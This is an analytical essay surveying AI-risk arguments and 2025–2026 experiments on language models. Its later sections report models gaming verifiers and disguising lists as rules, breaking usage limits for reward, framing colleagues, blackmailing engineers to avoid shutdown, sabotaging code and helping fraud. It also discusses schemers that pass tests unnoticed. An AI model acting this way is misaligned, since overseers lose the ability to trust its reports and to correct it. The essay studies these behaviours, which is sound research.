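Barnett argued that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, had thought. MIRI had considered it hard mainly because human values are so complicated. But GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it gave its answers in text that anyone could read. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic. He accepted that they had never expected advanced AI to fail to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

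Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences. He said that since 1996 he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict which answers a human would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because designers have to make the AI *want* something complex, and they have no reliable way to make it want anything. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but don't bring it any closer to working.

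### What the older texts will bear

Both sides appealed to Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, your mother is inside a burning building and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. You tell it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she may fall out of a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

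In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story is not about what an AI could fail to understand. The text supports him. The device is "not sentient" and doesn't take instructions in English, so it has no request to misunderstand. He also wrote that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, which concerns what the genie cares about. But the disaster happens because the user can't write down everything he wants. Yudkowsky tells the reader, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," which describes the specification problem.

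Another passage, from 2008, gives Barnett more support, because it describes a mistake that GPT-4 would not make. Yudkowsky was criticizing Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a network to recognize human happiness and build the result into an AI as its goal. He suggested that the network might treat a tiny picture of a smiley face like a real smile, so that a superintelligence would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a description of such an AI, which "appears to work fine during development" and turns catastrophic once it is smarter than its programmers. The superintelligence could surely tell a drawing from a happy person, but its goal would come from a network that could not, because the programmers trained it earlier, when machines understood much less.

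In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is given the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote, but it would still pursue the goal its programmers had coded. Grace's summary of the chapter that year, *Superintelligence 12*, answered the objection that a clever AI would know what we meant with "Yes, it knows". The distinction between understanding and caring therefore predates chat models and was not invented to explain them away. But Bostrom also described how hard it would be for a programmer to define happiness in a computer language, which has no such term.

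The passages Barnett collected from MIRI's publications show the same mixture. Its 2017 research agenda warned against relying on systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because a system must also pursue those goals. People, for example, know that natural selection favoured sex because it produces children, but they use contraception anyway. But Soares also wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the film in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI, and his first explanation was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about.

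These texts show that neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. They also show that Barnett was right about specification, which both writers treated as a difficulty in its own right.

Specification looked so hard because the older writers mostly assumed, without saying so, that no machine would understand ordinary language while its developers could still retrain it. With such a machine, developers can use its understanding to help specify what they want. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded another writer's line that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in 2013 that programmers can't ask a superintelligence how to write the small program from which it will grow. That is true, but it is an obstacle only if no weaker system can help. Bensinger later said that he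 and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early.

The premise that an AI will understand people only when it is too late to change the AI is paradigm-bound. It fits a hand-written program that rewrites itself until it is superintelligent, but it was false of GPT-4, which learned about human values from text while its developers could still retrain it.

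### How much a specification helps

A programmer may now be able to replace a long definition of human values with one line of code that asks a language model which outcome is better. A critic of Barnett pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that the person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model inside the AI could use everything the AI knows. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the rest of the system act on the answer.

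GPT-4's answers may also be less reliable as a target for an AI to optimize than as advice. Barnett's evidence came from people asking about ordinary outcomes. An AI that searches for the outcome GPT-4 rates highest will tend to find cases that GPT-4 gets wrong, just as the agent that turned over the Lego brick found the flaw in its reward. GPT-4's good judgement therefore shows that specification had become much easier, but it doesn't show that maximizing GPT-4's ratings would be safe.

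The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger offered a more theoretical reply. He argued that as an AI learns more about the world, it becomes easier to direct at any concept it has learned, including human values but also things nobody wants it to pursue. On this view, the outcome depends on whether training favours the intended goal over the others, and better understanding may make all of them easier to target by the same amount.

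Another participant asked how Yudkowsky's side knew that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. "Caring" about what people want can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a system cares if it usually does what people mean. In the strong sense, it would also do so in unfamiliar situations where it could gain something by not doing so. When Barnett returned to his case a year later, he centred it on the weak sense, stressing that language models not only understand instructions but carry them out as people intend. Chat models of 2023 cared in the weak sense, but their ordinary conversations gave little evidence about whether they cared in the strong sense.

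### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky argued that training would not produce caring in the strong sense. On the podcast *Bankless* in early 2023, he compared training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them wanting other things, such as ice cream. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent, published a long list of objections that year.

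Pope argued that evolution is a poor analogy for gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Evolution shapes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it can't directly edit what a person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts the network that contains the learned behaviour. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them value it, whereas a language model already has a concept of human values.

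Pope also denied that the modern taste for ice cream shows a trained mind behaving differently in a new environment. He argued that modern people are new learners who grew up with ice cream, ate it and found it rewarding. A closer comparison would be two AIs trained on different data, which we would expect to behave differently. His advice was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

Pope's objection greatly weakens evolution as evidence about machine learning, but his advice would not have prevented the CoinRun failure, where the reward was correct throughout. He admitted that his advice is hard to follow, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behaviour they don't know.

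Several of his other objections also uncover hidden premises:

- Yudkowsky pictured human minds as a tiny corner of a huge space of possible minds. Pope replied that developers do not pick minds at random from this space. They use a few training methods that work, and mostly human text, so they will get minds from a much smaller region.
- Yudkowsky set designers the task of getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. Pope replied that no human upbringing produces a person with only one goal like that. The task assumes that a good alignment method must work equally well for every goal, when it only has to work for the goals people want. Training is also easier where there are many examples of the goal in human behaviour.
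- Yudkowsky recommended the mindset of computer security, in which experts assume that attackers will find every weakness. Pope replied that attackers adapt to a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks, but gradient descent doesn't try to defeat the people using it.

Pope's answer about possible minds is itself paradigm-bound, because it assumes that AIs learn mostly by prediction. He described the leading method as a large amount of prediction and a "relatively small amount of reinforcement learning". The more a system learns from reward, the less we can infer from its training on human text about what it will pursue. His answer about security also assumes that training has not yet produced an AI that wants to deceive its developers. If it has, the developers do face an adversary, and one of Pope's disagreements with Yudkowsky was over whether training would produce such an AI.

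### Counting goals and counting networks

Another argument for expecting bad goals, which does not involve evolution, is that many more possible AIs are schemers than are not. A schemer pretends to be aligned during training in order to pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith discussed this argument in a 2023 report on scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

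| Step | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| What the good result requires | An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward | A network that handles new data well must compute a fairly specific function |
| What the bad result allows | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and earn high reward by pretending | An overfitting network can give almost any answer on new data |
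| The count | There are more possible schemers | There are more possible overfitting networks |
| The conclusion | Training will probably produce a schemer | Training will probably produce overfitting |

Belrose and Pope checked the overfitting argument against an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on only 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 right. The share of those that also get at least half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

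Belrose and Pope used work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad solutions, as the count assumes. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5 per cent. The bad solutions are often very close to the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't end up at them.

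Larger neural networks usually do better on new data than smaller ones, although before deep learning many experts assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would overfit.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The principle works for a fair die because someone made the die to land on each face equally often. In other cases, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we say only that an event either happens or doesn't, the principle gives any event a 50 per cent chance. Thorstad uses Dreamland to show the same weakness in counting reward functions.

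### Weighting the count

Defenders replied that a proper count gives more weight to the rules that training favours. Suppose 100 rules fit the training examples, and the designers want only one of them. If all the rules are equally likely, the chance of getting that one is 1 per cent. If training favours it 1,000 times as strongly as each of the others, the chance is 1,000 / 1,099, or about 91 per cent. In general, the probability of a bad result is the total weight of the bad rules divided by the total weight of all the rules that fit.

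Hubinger said that he had always meant to count the ways of implementing functions, not the functions (possible patterns of behaviour) themselves. If a simplified network stores 1,000 bits and memorizing the training examples takes 500, the other 500 can be anything, so 2^500 networks memorize the examples. If the general rule for addition takes only 100 bits, 900 are left free, so 2^900 networks add correctly. Counting implementations therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, as they do.

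This answers the overfitting parallel, but it does not restore the original argument. Its defenders now have to show that schemers have more weight than other AIs, and the variety of goals a schemer could have does not show this. Belrose made this point to Hubinger, who acknowledged that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception was likely. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument as a conditional claim that, "absent any strong reason to expect" the rarer result, we should expect the common one. Such a reason would come from how training works.

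One defence of the stronger claim is that a capable schemer will behave well in training whatever its goal is, so every long-term goal fits the training data, and many of those goals are as simple to describe as the goal of being helpful. This defence assumes that the AI can already plan far ahead and deceive people, that it knows it is in training, and that its goal is a separate part that could be swapped without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope objected to the last assumption. They argued that training a network as a whole usually works better than building it from interchangeable parts, so we shouldn't expect a separate "goal slot". The defence therefore has its own paradigm-bound premise, which fits an AI with a written goal better than a trained network. But scheming doesn't require a goal slot, since some people scheme even though human brains have no obvious slot for goals.

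CoinRun helps to show what the weights might look like. A huge number of strange rules fit the CoinRun training levels, and the agents learned none of them. Counting every rule equally also gives no reason to expect that moving the coin in a few levels would help so much. But the rule the agents did learn, "go right", was simple and wrong. Suppose that, among the 100 rules, training favours one bad rule 5,000 times as strongly as each of the other 98 bad rules. The chance of a bad result rises from about 9 per cent to about 84 per cent, although the number of bad rules hasn't changed. The useful question is therefore whether some particular bad goal is easy to learn, and counting the bad goals does very little to answer it.

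### How far the parallel goes

Carlsmith had described the strict counting argument without endorsing it. He preferred a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that there also seem to be many ways to overfit. Their reply shows that the number of ways something could happen is poor evidence that it is likely, but not that scheming is too unlikely to investigate.

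Overfitting and scheming also differ in how developers can find them. Developers detect overfitting by testing a network on data it hasn't seen. If the network fails, they collect more varied examples or change the training, and they release the version that works. Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalize as humans want, since it would not be economically useful otherwise. Critics objected that some of this success comes from engineers noticing failures and correcting them. A schemer would try to pass the tests, so the same process might not remove it.

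Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming cannot justify such a low number, because other evidence might support the same conclusion. They needed positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and offered only a few brief suggestions. One was that scheming takes long chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard for networks to carry out because they behave like collections of shallower networks. This reason is weaker now that reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, since a chain of reasoning no longer has to fit into a single pass through the network. The estimate therefore relied partly on how people used language models in early 2024.

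### Trying an argument on a known case

Belrose and Pope's method is useful well beyond this dispute. A critic applies the form of an argument to a different subject, where the same premises are true and the answer is already known, and checks whether the conclusion is true there. If it is false, the premises don't guarantee the conclusion. The defender then has to name a relevant difference between the cases, which often turns out to be the hidden premise. In this dispute, the hidden premise was a claim about what training favours.

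Counting arguments fail in at least one other known case. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that creationists use them against evolution. They count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, estimate that almost none of them work, and conclude that nature could not have found the working ones at random. But evolution keeps changes that help an organism survive and builds on them, rather than sampling sequences independently at random. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps from where it already is, so the number of bad networks is little evidence of where training will stop.

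The method works equally well on reassuring arguments. "The AI understands what its makers want, so it will do it" has the same form as "people understand what natural selection favoured, so they will do it", which is false because people use contraception. "The AI behaved well throughout training, so it will behave well afterwards" fails for the CoinRun agents. Defenders of either argument have to answer these counterexamples, and they may have a good answer, such as training that rewards the AI for following people's intentions in very varied situations.

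A known case can mislead when it differs from the new one in a relevant way. Yudkowsky used human evolution as a known case to test the claim that selecting a mind for some result makes it want that result, and humans seemed to refute the claim. Pope objected that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. A critic should therefore look for differences before relying on a known case, and a defender should explain why a difference changes the answer.

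### Risks from human-like AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein accepted that language models undermine much of the older case for concern but did not conclude that AI is safe. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), they argued that the classic arguments treated an AI's goals almost as a random draw from all possible goals, whereas an AI that learns by imitating people should have roughly human goals. They found it hard to imagine a language model consuming the solar system to make sure it had counted a user's paperclips correctly. They also cited the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it did not make catastrophe the default.

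Salib had also questioned whether an AI would want to improve itself the way Omohundro's chess robot does. If the AI doesn't know how to give a more powerful successor its own goals, building one is as risky for it as building AI is for humans. The chess robot avoids this problem by working out its goal exactly and then copying it into its successor. A trained network may have no exact goal to copy, so the argument for self-improvement depends on the AI's architecture.

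One of the two dangers that Salib and Goldstein thought their reassuring points leave open is that developers may move away from imitation. Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR). This resembles the training of AlphaZero, the game-playing program that developed strategies people find strange. Salib and Goldstein warned that such training might make an AI's goals less human. This warning conflicts with their argument that the latest models' reasoning skill is evidence that intelligence can grow through imitation without producing a maximizer, because by their own account some of that skill came from optimizing for correct answers.

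Their other concern depends on AI staying human-like. Humans are fairly well aligned with one another and still fight wars, partly because they compete for scarce resources and each side fears what the other will do. Humans and capable AI systems could end up in the same position. Salib and Goldstein therefore proposed giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that cooperating would bring greater benefits than fighting.

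Their proposal needs an AI that has lasting interests of its own and can gain or lose from a bargain. A chatbot that answers one question and then forgets it has little use for property. An agent that works for months and controls money might have more, depending on what its training has led it to want. The imitation of humans that made the paperclip story less plausible could also lead such an agent to compete for resources as humans do.

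## Experiments on language models trained with reinforcement, 2025–2026

Salib and Goldstein warned that reinforcement learning might make a language model's goals less human. Developers were by then training their leading models with RLVR, so researchers could test the warning. The experiments also tested older premises based on game-playing agents, thought experiments or ordinary chatbot conversations.

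### Reward hacking by models that can read the instructions

The agent that steered its boat in circles for points knew no English, but a language model can understand what a task is for and might therefore do it without exploiting flaws in the scoring. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program called a verifier checks whether the rule gives every train the right label. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule.

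The researchers tested for this by renaming the trains and rechecking the same answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, repeatedly submitted lists, and GPT-5 disguised one as a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classed as models without RLVR, submitted none. GPT-5-mini submitted no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models submitted 40 lists on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest.

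These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so a training experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model identically except for the verifier. The copy that only had to label the original trains correctly learned to submit lists increasingly often, while the copy whose answers also had to stay correct after the renaming did not. The experiment used only one kind of logic puzzle, but its result agrees with the earlier ones from RL agents. It supports the premise that training on a flawed measure produces systems that exploit the flaw, which should hold outside language models too. It weakens the reassuring premise that a model will do what people mean if it understands them, because the instructions plainly asked for the underlying pattern.

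Training can teach a model to break rules even when the reward accurately measures its work. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to complete computing jobs using an outside service. The instructions limited how much the model could use the service, and the reward measured the work it actually completed. In some tasks, the model could finish within the limit but would earn more by exceeding it. During training, the model completed more work and exceeded the limit more often. In one experiment, a quarter of the training tasks contained this conflict, and after 128 updates the model broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9 per cent of attempts.

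The limit was in the instructions but missing from the reward. Shen's remedy was to subtract a fixed penalty λ for any violation. The best permitted strategy then earns more than every forbidden one exactly when

λ > (best reward with a violation) − (best reward without one).

This is true of any system trained on reward, although only an experiment can show whether training finds the better strategy. In Shen's experiment, training usually found it. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, the penalty raised the share that the model completed without a violation from 53.1 to 89.1 per cent, and the model still did all the work. But developers can apply such a penalty only to violations they can detect.

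Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates this behaviour or the model already has it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which the hacking comes from the model as it was before RLVR, and another in which RLVR amplifies it. Shen found that training made existing violations more common and produced violations in cases where the model had committed none in 36 attempts before training. The dispute has limited bearing on arguments about other kinds of AI, because reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking without pretraining, as it did in the boat-racing agent.

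### Whether reward hacking spreads

Cheating on coding tests is only a nuisance by itself, so an argument for catastrophe needs it to come with something worse. It did in a study Anthropic published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) explains that models in that study learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's own coding environments and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including through sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly because they had no access to Anthropic's environments or the weights of its Claude models.

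Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore tried it with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models could cheat on programming problems in three ways. In one version, the researchers described the hacks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the hacks. All four models learned to cheat in the version with the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did so after training on the documents. These are the misalignment rates for the Olmo models in the document version, with two runs of each model:

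| Run | Average over six tests | Test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from a single test. In the worst run, framing a colleague accounted for about 10.8 (65 / 6) of the 12.8 points. Two of the four models became more misaligned from the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking can't be the whole explanation.

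In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov left out the documents and trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with many different weaknesses. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet both scored about zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one that it had also failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then told the model during training that reward hacking was unsafe and unacceptable, so that cheating would be more clearly disobedient. The model kept cheating, and its other behaviour hardly changed.

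Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of bad conduct, so they are capable of it. The researchers suspect that the invented documents in the earlier studies taught models to associate reward hacking with a malicious character. They also suggest that their own models learned separate tricks because the tasks were so varied, and they admit that their training may have been too weak. One commenter reported that several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

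The evidence is therefore mixed for the premise that a system that games its reward will also commit sabotage. If the documents made the difference, the spread from gaming to sabotage depends on the text a model learned from, and there is little reason to expect it in an AI that learned from reward alone.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner had argued that people must show that trained agents seek reward and can't infer it from the training method. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, designed a way to measure it. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about its grader, the process that scores its answers. For one copy, the documents reported that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences.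 They then counted how often each copy used the style:

Grader gap = (rate when the grader wants the style) − (rate when the grader wants the opposite)

If the two copies used the style 80 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that had only a general preference for the style would use it equally often in both copies, so the gap would be zero.

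The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, for example when finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. To check the method, they tested a version of GPT-OSS 120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

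Højmark and colleagues also cite two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. According to the card for Fable 5, the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward. Awareness of a grader does not imply an attempt to please it, so these findings are weaker evidence than the grader gap.

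This is the kind of evidence Turner asked for, and it supports his critics' claim that training can favour reward-seeking. The evidence applies only to systems that have a concept of a grader, which the CoinRun agents lacked. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest a further limit, because their cheating models often tried the first trick they came up with in an unfamiliar environment and then stopped, although a longer search would have earned more reward. A model can favour a grader's preferences that it has already learned without searching hard for what else would be rewarded. The older arguments about agents that seize control of their reward require that more persistent search.

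### Narrow lessons and broad changes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models learned by imitating examples, without rewards, but the result matters for reinforcement learning because it concerns how far behavior learned in one situation spreads to others.

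Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that training a model on insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, even when the code is the same. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Both sides of the dispute over counting arguments needed to know which solutions training favours. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, measured this for emergent misalignment. A model can learn to misbehave only in the intended area, but the researchers had to add a training penalty on changes in the model's output to get that result. General misalignment fits the training examples better than narrow misalignment, survives disturbances better, and has more influence on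 the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining. Training therefore favours this bad result for reasons unrelated to how many bad results are possible.

Reinforcement learning can also improve alignment beyond the behavior it trains, as researchers at OpenAI found when they trained a model on a set of beneficial traits. Removing emergent misalignment may be less straightforward, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide it until some feature of the context triggers it.

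Emergent misalignment supports the premise that a small mistake in training can produce aims nobody intended. It also weakens an assumption of the paperclip story, that a system can have one strange goal while the rest of its character stays the same. In these models, changing one trait also changed others. The particular combination of traits probably comes from human writing, in which people who secretly sabotage their work tend to have other bad qualities. An AI that had never learned from such writing would have no reason to connect insecure code with world domination, although a broad change might still be easier for it to learn than a narrow one.

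### One wrong goal or a hot mess

Omohundro and Bostrom described machines that pursue their goals more effectively as they become more intelligent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models really fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by behaving like a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They used a standard way of dividing up error:

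Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the right result, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose a robot should stop at a mark but stops 4 cm past it on half its runs and 6 cm past it on the other half. It overshoots by 5 cm on average, so its squared bias is 25, its variance is 1 and its total error is 26. A second robot stops 5 cm short of the mark half the time and 5 cm past it the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance and total error are both 25. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is about 4 per cent for the first robot, whose error is consistent, and 100 per cent for the second, whose error is erratic.

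The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and sometimes less, though this trend was noisy.

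The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

These results weaken the premise that greater capability automatically makes an AI pursue one goal more steadily. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a larger model has squared bias of 4 instead of 60 and variance of 16 instead of 40, its total error falls from 100 to 20. Its error-incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, even though its behaviour is less scattered.

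The study also left out seriously misspecified rewards, which the older arguments are mostly about. Hägele and colleagues believed that none of their tasks had such a reward, and they worried that consistent error would dominate wherever a capable model trained on one. In the experiments by Helff and Shen, where the reward conflicts with the instructions, models took the rewarded shortcut more often as they reasoned longer or trained further.

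Hägele and colleagues offer a counting argument as one explanation. Systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all systems whose state changes over time, so the researchers think we shouldn't expect an AI to be one without considerable effort. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting schemers applies here too, because training may favour these rare systems if developers reward models for completing long tasks.

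Their other explanation is that small errors accumulate unless something corrects them. This explanation is more likely to hold outside language models, since it applies to any agent that takes many steps. In their experiments, averaging several answers to a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo a step and try again.

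### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation, the persona selection model, for why training on one behavior can change others. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the personas of real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, called the Assistant. If a training example shows the Assistant secretly adding security flaws to code, the language model becomes more likely to portray the Assistant as the kind of character who would do that.

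Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. In another experiment, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the AI's goal in a thought experiment about misalignment. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged that goal, and suggest that the model took it from stories about AI in its training data.

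The theory may not cover everything a model does. In one test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the text. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Possible explanations range from traits of the Assistant leaking into other text to the whole network having acquired preferences of its own.

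They also point out that reinforcement learning has taught game-playing networks to pursue goals without any human examples, so an AI can act purposefully without a persona. They expect that much more post-training could make their theory less complete, although they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a related idea, that stories about AI shape how a model behaves. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and RLVR, without safety training.

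On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. In more realistic conversations, stories about good and bad AIs usually led to similar results, and on one test the copy trained on stories about bad AIs behaved better. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI tried only one collection of stories, so others might have a more lasting effect. Still, the result counts against the strongest version of the persona theory, in which the characters in a model's training data would still govern its behavior after a lot of reinforcement learning.

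If the persona selection model is broadly right, it weakens the premise that an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals, and favours Pope's view that training on human text leads to a much smaller set of possibilities. That set still includes ambitious, resentful and cruel characters. The theory is also paradigm-bound, because an AI that hasn't learned from text about characters has no personas to select.

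### Why a model would blackmail someone

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which looks like the behaviour Omohundro predicted. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) stress in *Teaching Claude Why* that the dilemmas were fictional. Philosophers soon used such results in the older debate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne did so after a critic complained that their examples of misalignment were several years old. They replied with cases from recent language models, including a Claude model that tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid shutdown.

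In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue instead that language models learn patterns of human dealings, including coercion, from laws, contracts, negotiations and histories. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways: by sharing within a group, by rank, by equal exchange and by price. They see blackmail as a combination of rank and price, because the blackmailer uses an advantage to impose a deal. On this account, RLHF makes cooperative patterns more prominent without removing the others. A model that has damaging information and few alternatives, and whose operation is threatened, may then resort to blackmail, as people in that position often have.

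This differs from the persona theory, which looks for the cause in the Assistant's character. Sornette and colleagues look for it in the situation, so they would expect even a model with a generally decent character to make threats under enough pressure. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Why the model makes threats | What should make threats rarer | An AI that never learned from human text |
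|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Staying in operation helps it achieve its goal | A goal that shutdown doesn't obstruct | Would still have a reason to make threats |
| Persona selection | It is portraying a character who would | Training on better characters | Would have no such character to portray |
| Learned human dealings | People under similar pressure often do | Less one-sided power and more ways out | Would have no such pattern to copy |

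More than one explanation may be true, since a model could learn from people that threats are useful and then use them to achieve a goal. Sornette and colleagues argue mainly from social theory and the contents of human writing. Their account can also be fitted too easily to whatever a model does, because human history contains an example of almost any conduct. It becomes testable only when someone specifies in advance which features of a situation will lead to threats and then varies them one at a time.

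Not all later failures seem to come from a drive for survival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower does little to keep a model running, but it is recognizably something a person might do. This case, at least, favours the explanations based on human text.

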